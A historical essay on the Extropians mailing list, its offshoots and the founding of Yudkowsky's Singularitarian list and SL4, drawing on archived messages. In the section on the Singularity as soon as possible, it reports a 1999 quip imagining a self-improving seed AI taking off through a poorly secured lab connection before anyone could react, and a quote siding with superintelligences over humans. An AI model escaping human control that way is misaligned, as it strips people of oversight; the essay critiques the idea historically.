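# From the Extropians mailing list to SL4: how an early online forum on the Singularity formed

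## The Extropians list and its offshoots, 1991 to 1998

The Extropians mailing list began in 1991 and was the main online meeting place through the 1990s for transhumanists, who believe people should use technology to go beyond present human limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Discussion on the list was strongly libertarian, and subscribers argued about freezing the dead, copying minds into computers and doing without the state. In February 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a regular on the list, opened SL4, a smaller moderated list for the most extreme futurist subjects. Some of the same people took part.

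On an email discussion list, subscribers write to one shared address, and a program sends each message, including replies, to all the others. A busy list fills their inboxes. Joining the Extropians list took a single email. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute*, told newcomers to put only "subscribe extropians" and their own address in the body of the message.

### A magazine, then a list

Max More, who wrote those instructions, grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor, studied at Oxford and then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy. There he and Tom W. Bell, another graduate student, who wrote as T.O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, dates the first issue to August/September 1988 and puts the print run at 50 copies. Reboil's *Extropy* page, which lists the magazine's contents, credits the article "Privately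 Produced Law" to Bell, while the sociologist James Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism*, credits it to Morrow.

The magazine's title, *Extropy*, is an invented opposite of "entropy". *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. Goertzel calls it a philosophical term rather than a scientific one, which seems right, since the definition includes no way to measure these qualities. Extropianism, the philosophy More built around the word, is his version of transhumanism and combines technological optimism with support for individual liberty and distrust of the state.

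Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the email list in 1991, as More (2001) confirmed in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*. In 1992, More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute, the nonprofit that came to run the list.

By the middle of the decade, the mailing list was more active than the institute. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper the *Observer*, McClellan (1995) reported that the institute operated from an upstairs room in More's apartment and was "just scraping by" on about 360 paid-up members. Another 500 people were checking the mailing list, which McClellan called the real Extropian meeting place. Hughes adds that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another one.

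### What the subscribers talked about

Messages from the first five years are not public, so the magazine is probably the best guide to the early conversation. Many people came to the Extropians through cryonics, the freezing of a legally dead person in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Max More had signed up with the cryonics company Alcor as a student, the first person in Europe to do so. McClellan also met a maker of science-fiction film props who had signed a cryonics contract after a car crash and found the Extropians that way.

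The magazine repeatedly covered uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer. Ralph Merkle wrote on it in issue 11, and in issue 13 Robin Hanson asked what would follow if uploads came before other advances. One Extropian told McClellan that he pictured himself with several bodies and several copies, at least one of them female. The magazine also mixed engineering with social speculation in its coverage of nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules. A forum in issue 12, titled "Nanarchy", discussed automated police and defence systems, with Hanson, the cryptographers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology.

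Bell's "Privately Produced Law" appeared in issue 7, in 1991, alongside More's "Order Without Orderers". The idea of privately produced law, which Hughes traces to the economist David Friedman, is that competing private firms could replace government in supplying legal rules and enforcement. Digital money was part of the same project. Finney explained in issue 10 how electronic cash could protect privacy, More wrote in issue 15 about Friedrich Hayek's proposal to end state control of money, and Szabo described "smart contracts", agreements that software carries out, in issue 16. Alongside the politics, Finney, Szabo and a third cryptographer, Wei Dai, posted a good deal of hard technical and mathematical detail to the list, according to a CryptoCoinsNews article on the Extropian roots of Bitcoin.

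The Extropians also discussed the Singularity, the expected point at which greater-than-human intelligence appears and the future becomes very hard to predict. Hughes credits the concept to a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who had artificial intelligence in mind. The Extropians used the word more loosely, for a rupture that might come from genetics, computing, nanotechnology or some mixture of them. In a poll of list members in early 2002, 21 per cent of respondents expected no such event, only equal acceleration everywhere. The average guess for the next great upheaval was 2017.

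### How libertarian it was

In version 3.0 of his principles, from 1998, More cautioned that they were not absolute truths and did not specify particular beliefs, technologies or conclusions. In the political principle, "Open Society", he favoured free speech, the rule of law and decentralised power, and preferred "exchange over compulsion". He wrote that Extropians could pursue their goals in "numerous types of open social orders", but not under theocracy or authoritarian rule. He also wanted self-improvement to be combined with honesty and benevolence towards others.

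This text was softer than the versions of the early 1990s, in which the corresponding principle was "Spontaneous Order". Hughes glosses that principle as the belief, taken from Hayek and Ayn Rand, that an anarchistic market creates order while the state destroys it. Hughes dates the change to 2000, but More's text carries a 1998 copyright. More was still using the older tone shortly before the revision. More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, advertised a magazine that would cover, among much else, "how to abolish income tax", and included both death and centralised, coercive government in a short list of things that people wrongly took to be inevitable.

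The milder wording did not persuade Goertzel. In his essay, he quotes the "Open Society" principle, then observes that Extropian doctrine ruled out socialists and that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish all or nearly all government. He called this outlook "libertarian transhumanism". He was bothered most by its coldness towards the people technology would leave behind. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, an Extropian hero, who told the critic Mark Dery in 1993 that the social and economic consequences of robots were "largely irrelevant", because humans would drop away "like the second stage of a rocket". He also remembers his friend Sasha Chislenko saying, only half joking, that air should have a price and that people who could not pay it should suffocate.

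Goertzel had tried the list around 1995 or 1996. He suggested to subscribers that compassion might be an ethical universal that holds across cultures and even species, and hoped for a deep discussion. He got a little flaming and some rebuttals in the style of Ayn Rand, and then everyone returned to their earlier subjects. New subscribers at the time got 30 free days before they owed an annual fee. Goertzel let his free period run out, though he was impressed that charging for an email list was philosophically consistent.

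The essay is better evidence of how the list felt to a dissenter than of what More taught. For instance, More had argued to McClellan that anybody can pollute the air and the oceans without paying for it, so private owners would use them more rationally. Chislenko's remark about air is a much harsher version of that argument. More also told McClellan that the benefits of the future would trickle down to everyone in the long run. Goertzel thought that claim plausible but wrong, and Extropians wrote so little about it that he wondered how seriously any of them took it.

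His "vast majority" can be compared with the 2002 poll, which Hughes reports. In it, 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15 per cent held some other position, usually in favour of a minimal state. Together they were a clear majority, though their views varied. The share may well have been higher earlier, since Hughes also describes a growing number of non-libertarian voices on the list in the later 1990s. More than 80 per cent of the respondents were men, and Hughes mentions women who left over an adolescent, hyper-masculine style of argument. Hughes was not neutral, since he was campaigning for a more democratic transhumanism, but on the main point he quotes a sympathetic insider, Anders Sandberg, who founded a Swedish transhumanist group. In 1994 Sandberg described Extropianism as a combination of transhumanist ideas and libertarianism, and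 thought it the most widespread version of transhumanism on the internet.

### Too much mail, then too little

The list's success nearly ended it early on. The main account comes from Timothy C. May, a prolific contributor who left. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (May, 1996), he compares a lively list to a crowded bar and a dead one to an empty bar "with only a few drunks staring into their beers". He was writing to Cypherpunks, a very busy list begun in October 1992 for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. May recalls that the Extropians list carried more messages a day than Cypherpunks for most of 1993.

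By late 1993 subscribers were complaining about noise on the list. The people running it tried a system for rating messages and the people who posted them, then tried to set quotas on how many messages each person could post. May thought these measures were well-intentioned but worse than the problem. He and Metzger, the list's founder, had both left by early 1994, "for our own reasons", as May put it, so the quotas may not have been why they left. More recalls only that Metzger, once "an incredibly prolific poster", quit abruptly.

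Traffic on the list dropped steeply. That June, Wilson (1994) forwarded a weekly count to the Cypherpunks in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*, with a joke to May about how quiet the list had become since he left. The count showed 24 messages from 21 people, about three a day, and nobody had written more than twice. One long message from More made up nearly a fifth of the text. By January 1996, May had heard from his sources that traffic had fallen below one message a day, but this was hearsay, and he invited current subscribers to correct him.

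Then the list recovered. In July 1996 it moved to a new server under a new administrator, David McFadzean, and its messages began to appear in a public archive on the web. More (1996) marked the occasion by reposting *The Extropian Principles*, since many newer subscribers might never have read them. The public archive runs from that summer to 2003 and holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors. That averages about 45 messages a day over roughly eight years, compared with three a day in June 1994. It is hard to tell whether the new server and the open archive caused the revival or only coincided with it.

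Those 130,000 messages leave out the founding years. The old list was private, and subscribers could not copy its messages to outsiders. When someone asked for the back files in August 1996, More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, answered that there was no archive for the first five years and suggested that people might repost their best old messages. The reasons for the privacy were already unclear. Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, guessed that somebody had once tried to sell the list's archives on AMIX, an early online market for information, and complained that a person who knew the history had refused to tell him. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, replied that there was no secrecy involved. Freeman knew of two advantages of the privacy, but he did not think either was the reason for it. One was that people could say what they thought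 with some confidence that it would not reach their employers.

The matter came up again in June 1999, when Yudkowsky learned of the gap. In *Re: Nextropians* (1999), he compared it, largely in capital letters, to the burning of a great library. More told him to relax in a reply with the same title. He wrote that he had practically all of the list since it began "in 1991 or 1992", and he believed that at least a couple of other people had it too. The early messages therefore probably survived in private hands, but publishing them would take the consent of everyone who wrote them.

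### Smaller lists

The Extropians list carried dozens of messages a day on subjects including cryonics, tax and the physics of wormholes, which gave subscribers a reason to take a favourite subject elsewhere. Some offshoots were only regional. In March 1997 the institute had local lists for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and the East Coast, and by November it had added Canada and Europe. There was also a rival general list called "transhuman", and in August 1996 one subscriber complained that having both was overkill and split the available forces. More, in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, answered that the Extropians list had the better signal-to-noise ratio and "far fewer nasty fights", and that there was no chance it would close and leave the other list with a monopoly.

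The everything-list is the clearest case of a topic moving from the Extropians list to a list of its own. Wei Dai came to the Extropians list from Cypherpunks and started his first thread there in September 1997, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. On January 11, 1998, he started another, "algorithmic complexity of God", and the discussion turned to the idea that all possible universes exist. Four days later, in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God*, Dai (1998) wrote that he wanted to continue the discussion but was "not sure if the extropian list is the right place". He said he would set up a new list and announce it when it was ready.

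The "everything" mailing list was ready in under four hours. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) invited the Extropians to discuss what the set of all possible universes is, and what probability a person should give to being in any one of them. He also asked why the future seems more random than the past. As a starting point, he suggested three papers, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and the physicist Max Tegmark. The announcement does not discuss libertarianism or life extension.

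Dai's new list reached the critical mass that keeps people writing, which May thought small lists seldom did. May wrote in 1996 that several attempts to split off parts of Cypherpunks had failed for this reason, and he thought it far easier to filter a noisy list than to revive an inactive one. Dai was still starting threads on his list in 2010. He also stayed active on the Extropians list, where he started a thread about a market in human capital within a month of the new list's announcement and continued to start threads until 2003.

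## Yudkowsky on the Extropians list and the first Singularity lists, 1996 to 1999

Eliezer Yudkowsky began arguing with the Extropians in his late teens. He had left mainstream schooling after burning out at 11, according to an unfriendly book review in the New Statesman (2025) that draws on his autobiography. He learned about transhumanism from Ed Regis's popular book *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*.

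In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the other subscribers that after reading Regis he wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite science-fiction worlds and build his own planet. Then he borrowed Vernor Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers* from the library. On page 47, Vinge wrote that history would reach a point where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky immediately thought that Vinge was right, and then that he now knew what he would do with the rest of his life.

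A few months later, Yudkowsky published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity", on his own web page. He announced it to the list on November 18, 1996, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, as of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". The essay was meant to convey how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and how futile it was to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Yudkowsky explained in 1999 that an interim meaning is what a person lives by while the real one is unknown.

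The same message advertised a companion page, *Algernon's Law* (1996), a guide to raising human intelligence by brain surgery. Its rule was that any simple major enhancement to intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage, presumably because evolution would otherwise have made the change already. Anyone who gained such an enhancement would therefore be worse off in some other way.

### The Singularity as soon as possible

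By September 1998 Yudkowsky thought he had got large parts of the essay wrong. In 1996 he had been sure that the Powers, Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and had concluded that he would survive and become one. He still expected them to be ethical in 1998, but thought they might take people apart for spare atoms anyway, for efficiency.

This did not make him want to wait. He wrote that some generation would have to choose between Singularity and extinction sooner or later, so "Why push it off, even if we could?" He found that his dedication hardly changed when he varied the odds of the different outcomes between 0 and 90 per cent. In January 1999 he told another subscriber, Keith Elis, that he would side with superintelligences if they came into conflict with humans. "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them", he wrote, though he did not expect them to treat him any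 better for it.

Yudkowsky also expected the change to be quick. In August 1999 a subscriber asked what people meant by surviving the Singularity. Eugene Leitl answered that the times might become too interesting for monkeys to survive, and that getting there meant crossing "a sea of turmoil". "Untrue," Yudkowsky replied. He said it would take only a planetary computer network, some open-source code for a seed AI (a program that can make itself more intelligent by improving its own code), and a lab at the nanotechnology company Zyvex with a poorly secured internet connection. Then "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", he wrote, though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

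The reply is half a joke, but its recipe depends on weak security and has no step for checking what the AI would do to people. Yudkowsky later took up that problem. In a 2001 revision of his manifesto, *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He wrote that things had become more complicated since the invention of Friendly AI, his name for advanced AI designed to have goals that are good for humans.

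### The debate on Vinge's Singularity

In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get the whole list to examine Vinge's version of the Singularity. *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) reprints 15 messages from the two weeks that followed.

Hal Finney questioned a popular analogy in which posthumans stand as far above people as people stand above insects, so that people have no hope of predicting them. He objected that insects do not understand anything, so a fair comparison has to start from something they can do. Insects do have a working model of their surroundings, which include humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, and so escapes some of the people who try to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside humans. Finney thought people might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans without following their thoughts. This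 hope is fairly modest, since avoiding large animals can save a butterfly from a child with a net but not from insecticide.

Hanson asked why anyone expected such rapid growth. He read Vinge as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. He objected that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years in which brains ran no faster, and that computers had become much faster over the last century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking to matter, but that they would supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even this implied a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might be too slow for what Vinge had in mind.

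The closest thing Hanson had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth was in "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky had started from the observation that computer performance doubles every couple of years. At that rate, computers would match human brains around 2035 and could then do the research that makes computers faster. Their first doubling takes two years. But now they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total time is

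2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years,

and at the end of it computing power is infinite. Yudkowsky called this projection "fairly pessimistic", because it made the machines faster without making them any cleverer.

Hanson questioned the assumption that more thinking shortens the doubling time. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but hardware doubling times had not shortened to match. He did not think anyone would expect the doubling time to halve if companies doubled the number of computer researchers next year. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and he saw no reason for the process to become explosive rather than exponential. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, also on Hanson's website, one commenter remarks that a simple "resistive term", something like friction, can make any singularity non-singular.

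Yudkowsky gave up the calculation but kept the conclusion. He wrote that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to describe a plausible scenario, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence itself. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a "Manhattan Project" to help, he could build an AI with transhuman scientific abilities in under five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. "Because I, personally, think I can do it", he wrote, though he allowed that others might be able to as well. This reply did not really answer Hanson's objections about past growth rates, which were specific enough to check against data.

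Vinge joined the discussion on September 16, through Hanson. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring progress that people could understand less well than earlier advances. He thought the most likely outcome was a very sudden takeoff, and the next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage such complex software. Hanson, who had hoped for something more definite, wrote "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

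Some of the confusion was about the word "Singularity". Sullivan had suggested that the Singularity might already have happened, since companies make things like the Boeing 747 that no single person can fully understand. In *Singularity: Horizon* (1998), Yudkowsky proposed using "Transcendence" for the total remaking of the world by superintelligences, and "Horizon" for a change of pace that makes the world incomprehensible to people from an earlier age. He listed five such paces in human history: hunter-gatherer, agricultural, printing-press, industrial and, still to come, an internet that instantly finds each reader the most useful information.

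He thought companies belonged with the Horizon mainly because they are slow. A superintelligence no smarter than a company but a thousand times faster would make a year of technological progress in about nine hours. This argument is stronger than the one in the essay because it does not depend on the runaway feedback that Hanson disputed, but it assumes that the fast machine exists.

Two days after Vinge's reply, Yudkowsky retold the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In his version, each man sees the Singularity through his own profession. Hanson, the economist, expects it to proceed at "a rapid but knowable pace", and Yudkowsky, a "cognitive engineer", values intelligence above everything else. The last verse is "And they are still debating." Mitchell Porter, another subscriber, then announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin.

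One subscriber, den Otter, had argued that people who began preparing at once, and who became rich enough to set up their own superintelligence research facility, had a real chance of success. Porter responded by creating superint, a list for discussing the nature of superintelligence and how to achieve it, on OneList, a web service that let anyone start a mailing list. On September 8, den Otter (1998), in *Singularity mailing list*, recommended a second OneList group as a supplement: transtopia, which covered practical ways to prepare for the Singularity and survive it.

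### Shock levels

Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels came out of an argument about Congress. When the politician Newt Gingrich was stepping down in November 1998, a subscriber called it the best political news of the week. Yudkowsky defended Gingrich as a man who at least believed in freedom and had some feeling for the future. His message of November 9, *Re: Gingrich, Moynihan step down* (1998), seems to be the earliest text of the scale, and ranks people by the ideas they could contemplate "without flinching".

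| Shock level | Ideas a person can accept calmly | Yudkowsky's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None of those below | The US Congress, which kept trying to censor the internet |
| 1 | Virtual reality | Technophiles and *Wired* magazine |
| 2 | Medical immortality, interplanetary exploration | The average science-fiction fan |
| 3 | Nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading | The average Extropian |
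| 4 | The Singularity, minds far beyond human, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

He meant the scale partly as advice on persuasion. He wrote that nobody can introduce a person to an idea more than one level above their own. Someone who still worries about virtual reality may be ready to hear about medical immortality, but talk of nanotechnology will only frighten them, even if they believe it. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, liked this use of the scale and called it "a key tool of memetic engineering" in a notice on its website. Memetic engineering means deliberately designing ideas so that they spread.

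The scale put the average reader of the message at level 3, one step below the Singularitarians. Yudkowsky wrote that very few people were at level 4, and that he had been too enthusiastic to be one of them when he wrote "Staring into the Singularity".

People soon began to use the levels to measure how exotic someone's interests were. In October 2000 Alex Bokov suggested that New Agers scored high on the scale and only lacked critical thinking. Yudkowsky replied that the levels were supposed to measure what no longer shocks a person, which put New Agers at about minus 3, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". He conceded that nearly everyone now used the scale the other way and that he should probably revise the document someday.

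Level 4 also fits oddly with the other levels. A contributor to *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, a later discussion on the web forum LessWrong, noted that the lower levels combine many technologies, while level 4 concerns the consequences of only one, superhuman intelligence. That may be why a mailing list could take the name SL4 in February 2000.

### "Can we please dekookify the list?"

In February 1999 the Extropians were complaining about noise again, as they had in 1993. Brian Atkins, a subscriber who would help found the Singularity Institute the following year, offered the Extropy Institute at least $10,000 a year for five years if the list made progress in getting rid of its "kooks". He thought newcomers should not have to face the "raw feed".

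Harvey Newstrom urged the institute to agree on a plan before it lost the offer of money. He suggested that volunteers move off-topic messages to a second list, or that software do so by keyword, starting with "guns", "CIA", "UFO" and "TWA*800", after the airliner that exploded in 1996. Atkins preferred to let readers vote by clicking links in each message if the thread had gone off topic or the message's author was a kook. The software would then end bad threads and cut off bad posters. In *Improving the list*, Chislenko (1999) also favoured software, and noted that $10,000 would pay for a full-time developer in Russia.

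Yudkowsky's plan relied on three people he called the "most prominent Extropians", Max More, Anders Sandberg and Lee Daniel Crocker. Newcomers would get a filtered version of the list. If one of the three marked a message down, it would disappear from the filtered archive unless another marked it up. Other members could also vote, through links in a daily email. Four minutes later, Yudkowsky proposed a simpler way to start, by giving the three men a veto and paying them out of Atkins's money.

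Natasha Vita-More, an artist and prominent Extropian, called this adolescent. She told Yudkowsky to find inviting ways to contribute to the institute, instead of "perpetually alienating and placing one person above another". Yudkowsky answered, "Oh, give me a break." He wrote that somebody had to nominate people, since the culture forbade them from nominating themselves. He had also left himself off the list, and he said that a list of only three obviously omitted many others who deserved a place.

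One of his nominees turned the job down. Crocker was "strongly in favor of continued anarchy". He compared filtering to the overuse of antibiotics, arguing that people who never meet bad ideas lose the ability to deal with them, and that the bad ideas that survive get tougher. Atkins said this made sense but that he would still send his cheque the next day. Troyan (1999), in *META: Problems with collaborative filtering*, worried that once enough readers had used the voting schemes to mark someone as a kook, nobody would read him, so nobody would notice if he improved.

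Greg Burch (1999), a director of the Extropy Institute, gave something closer to an official answer in *META: Improving the list*. He recalled that the original list had run on custom-built software under its own charter of self-government, and that volunteers had been unable to maintain either. He wanted the forum to stay open and informal, and suggested that people take long specialised discussions to private email or a "daughter list", which OneList had made easier than ever to start. By June, More was also considering more focused lists alongside a general one.

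### The Singularitarian list

Yudkowsky announced his own restricted list on April 5, 1999, five weeks after Burch's advice. The charter, which he sent to the Extropians in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th". The covering message gives the correct date, April 11; March 11 was a Thursday.

The charter calls the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list". Yudkowsky admired the list at its best, as a group of extremely intelligent people "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock". But he reported repeated complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do anything, and too many low-quality posts.

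Yudkowsky wanted to address the shortage of resources by recruiting people who had them. He wanted a list that could attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers, and he said openly that admission would follow supply and demand. Singularitarians had plenty of brains but little money, so he would relax the standard of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested. Everyone else would have to meet the strictest standards of intelligence, manners and spelling.

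Yudkowsky had failed in February to get a gatekeeper for the Extropians list, and on this list he approved each member himself to keep up quality. Applicants he did not know had to send a proposed first post, some information about themselves or a reason why he should be "begging" them to join. He feared a "nightmare scenario" in which enthusiastic idiots argued with everything on ideological grounds until the real Singularitarians left. No moderator checked messages before they went out, but he could remove people who strayed off topic, reasoned badly or made private messages public.

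As for what to do now, most posts were to be announcements, with extended discussion reserved for actual projects and business proposals. The charter excluded four kinds of question:

- whether a future is desirable in principle
- techniques for personal improvement
- philosophy, ethics and morality
- anything that did not bear on an immediate choice towards a reachable goal

Members could briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action. They were supposed to take other ethical questions, which Yudkowsky called "entirely legitimate", to the Extropians list.

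These exclusions covered much of what Extropians liked to discuss, including the "anarchocapitalistic ethics" that the charter lists among their favourite topics. They also ruled out any general argument about whether the Singularity was a good idea. This was a serious question, since Yudkowsky had accepted seven months earlier that the Singularity might kill everyone. The rule makes sense for a working group whose members have already agreed on the goal, but it gave them little opportunity to notice if the goal was wrong.

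Two days before the launch, Yudkowsky (1999) answered some of the subscribers' questions in *Singularitarians policy*. He was thinking of sending the Extropians a weekly summary with the names and proprietary ideas removed. Silent members were welcome if they were trying to bring the Singularity about. People who were merely curious could read the summary instead, because their presence on the list would make others less willing to share ideas. He kept the spelling rule mainly as an easy test of "cluefulness", and excused non-native speakers.

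The list's name used "Singularitarian" in a new sense. An earlier definition, by someone else, described a Singularitarian as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky changed this to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". A Singularitarian now had to do more than believe in a Singularity, and could not want one only for themselves, but had to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. He also wrote that several transhumanist philosophies were selfish at their foundations, and blamed this on an overreaction against communism.

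Not every Extropian accepted that the Singularitarians had moved ahead of them. In January 2000 a subscriber worried that Extropians were losing their edge now that uploading had reached prime-time television, and another answered, "Join the Singularitarians." Max More replied that many Extropians "are and long have been singularitarians". In his view, Singularitarians had to believe in a Singularity, however defined, while Extropians might expect one but did not need to. He also found it bizarre that anyone would regret their ideas catching on.

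## SL4 from February 2000: its subject, its rules and how it differed

SL4's first message appeared on February 6, 2000, ten months after Yudkowsky opened the Singularitarian list. Issa Rice gives that date in the *Timeline of the rationality community*, citing the list archive's date index. The LessWrong wiki puts the start around 2001, which is too late, because people were already writing to sl4@onelist.com in March 2000.

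SL4 is named after the top level of Yudkowsky's scale of shock levels. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former subscriber remembers that Yudkowsky started the list so that people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas. Members discussed "all kinds of wild ideas", but the main one was artificial general intelligence, a program that can think about any subject, as people can.

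Some early messages were tamer than the list's name suggested. On March 12 a member called Patrick forwarded a *Washington Post* story about Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that self-replicating machines and organisms could cause "something like extinction" within two generations. Three weeks later Greg A, who ran a company called Fact Technologies, replied that his answer was to automate social behaviour along with physical and digital work, so that technology would reinforce basic human traits. His working example, a telephone assistant that he rated as highly as a high-school intern, would barely reach level 1 on Yudkowsky's scale.

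By April 2001, SL4's members were discussing an open-source seed AI, the public's reaction to the Singularity, and how the Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that Yudkowsky and Atkins had helped found in July 2000, should deal with the media. That month, on the Extropians list, Adrian Tymes urged Yudkowsky to publish his AI design notes in enough detail for others to build from them. Tymes thought that complex projects never get finished when one person keeps everything to himself. He also saw a small chance, a few per cent at best, that Yudkowsky's handling of sudden publicity would settle whether the Singularity came by 2010 with Friendly AI or after 2030 without it. A subscriber named Paul pointed Tymes to SL4's public archive.

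SL4 began on OneList, which also hosted Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list. By April 2001 its archive was on another site, sysopmind.com, and by 2003 the list had its own address at sl4.org. In 2004, according to SL4's chat page, sl4.org ran on the same machine as the Extropy Institute, and anyone who connected to one also saw the other's chat rooms. The two were not affiliated, according to the page, but there was "considerable overlap" between the people in the rooms.

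### "Topic focus" and "free speech"

Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, warned the Extropians that SL4 was a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and that advanced topics were usually preferred to "rehashing the basics". He was inviting them to drop by SL4's first live discussion, for which the Extropy Institute lent its chat server in February 2002. He had not decided whether live conversation needed moderating in the same way as email.

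The chat room ended up much looser than the list. The 2004 page encouraged friendly chat and described the room as "sometimes newbie-friendly. (Sometimes.)" It also warned that a helpful stranger there might be someone who "thinks the Singularity is a kind of fish".

Yudkowsky brought his impatience with beginners to SL4 from the Singularitarian list. In that list's 1999 charter, he wrote that it would not introduce anyone to online manners or advanced technology, and that people who broke its discipline would get a "gentle referral" to the Extropians. He also kept the right to enforce the topic, and went further by making SL4 a moderated list, which the 1999 list was not.

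He dropped the Singularitarian list's narrow practical purpose, which had left little room for debate. On that list, a member could post an opinion as an article, another member could respond, and the author could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could go to the Extropians list, or wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality.

SL4's subject was the Singularity, and members could argue about it at length. They could also argue about ethics, which the charter had excluded. In May 2003 members had a long debate about what values to give an AI, and it split into so many threads that one of the main participants had to gather them into a single reply. Under the earlier rules, most of that debate would have gone to the Extropians list.

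SL4 also had an archive that anyone on the web could read, whereas messages to the 1999 list had been private by default. Yudkowsky probably stopped vetting each member too, since by the end of 2000 he was telling the Extropians that barriers to entry kill a list.

### How the Extropians tried to manage their list

The Extropians had not settled their argument about noise on the list. On February 5, 2000, the day before SL4's first message, the Australian programmer Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, asked whether the list had a moderated or filtered version. Assange (2000) wanted to get rid of the paranoid posters, the "area 51 debutantes" and the do-it-yourself guides to sex organ modification. He did not mention SL4, and nothing indicates that he prompted it. Yudkowsky had already been trying to get a filtered Extropians list for a year.

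In November 2000, Max More began requiring new subscribers to the Extropians list to give their true name and a telephone number that the Extropy Institute could check, unless they belonged to the institute. He called this a stop-gap against people who joined to cause trouble.

Yudkowsky thought the approval procedure would kill the Extropians list. In *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure* (2000), he wrote that the list was useful mainly as "a de facto major rendezvous point for futurists", which was the first reason he gave for staying. He wanted moderators who were "less reluctant to exercise the power that they have", and he wanted them to vet messages rather than addresses, by reading the first five messages from each new poster before anyone else did.

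This was a change from 1999, when he had vetted every member of his own list. The two positions can be reconciled, since a working group doesn't need strangers the way a meeting place does. But SL4 was nine months old when he advised More, and his advice suggests how he had come to think a public list should work.

Atkins, by now a director of the Singularity Institute, disagreed with his colleague Yudkowsky and advised him to "think like a black hat", a malicious hacker who would send five harmless messages, wait for the moderator to relax, and then start flaming. If the moderators threw him out, he could sign up again five minutes later with a different Hotmail address. Agreeing with Atkins, More reminded everyone that the measure was temporary and thought that two or three people were "wildly overreacting".

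Assange was one of the objectors. In *Approval Procedure* (2000), he told More that he ran several busy lists himself and that this was a "*completely* inappropriate" way to run one. He argued that demanding identification meant demanding the power to retaliate. He suggested instead "Just moderate the list", with several moderators if one seemed too few. He had given up on the full list long before and was reading a version filtered by someone called Damian.

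Assange and Yudkowsky both asked for a moderator in the name of openness. They had a point, because with a phone number the institute knows whom to blame for a bad message but can't stop it. Atkins's objection is also right, but it applies equally to More's scheme, because a patient troublemaker can get a telephone.

The following spring, Atkins angrily asked the few real Extropians left to educate the "newbies, trolls, and gibbering incompetents" who had made the list almost unusable. Neal Blaikie replied that the list was an open forum, not an "elitist clique of single-minded drones", and that if Atkins disliked it, he could start his own list and make people take a test or sign an oath.

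Atkins (2001), in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, compared two groups of subject lines to show how the list had changed. The 1996 group contained "The Great Filter", "Controlling AI", "The SI That Ate Chicago" and about twenty more. The recent group included "Gun Control & Crime", "Fluoridation?", "RoboDog Kills Man" and "Dead Chickens: The Cluck Stops Here". He concluded that the list had become "little more than a current events chat list", but then conceded that plenty of good threads remained. The comparison is weak evidence because he was making a case and, although he said he had picked the older titles at random, they came from roughly the first fifth of the 1996 messages.

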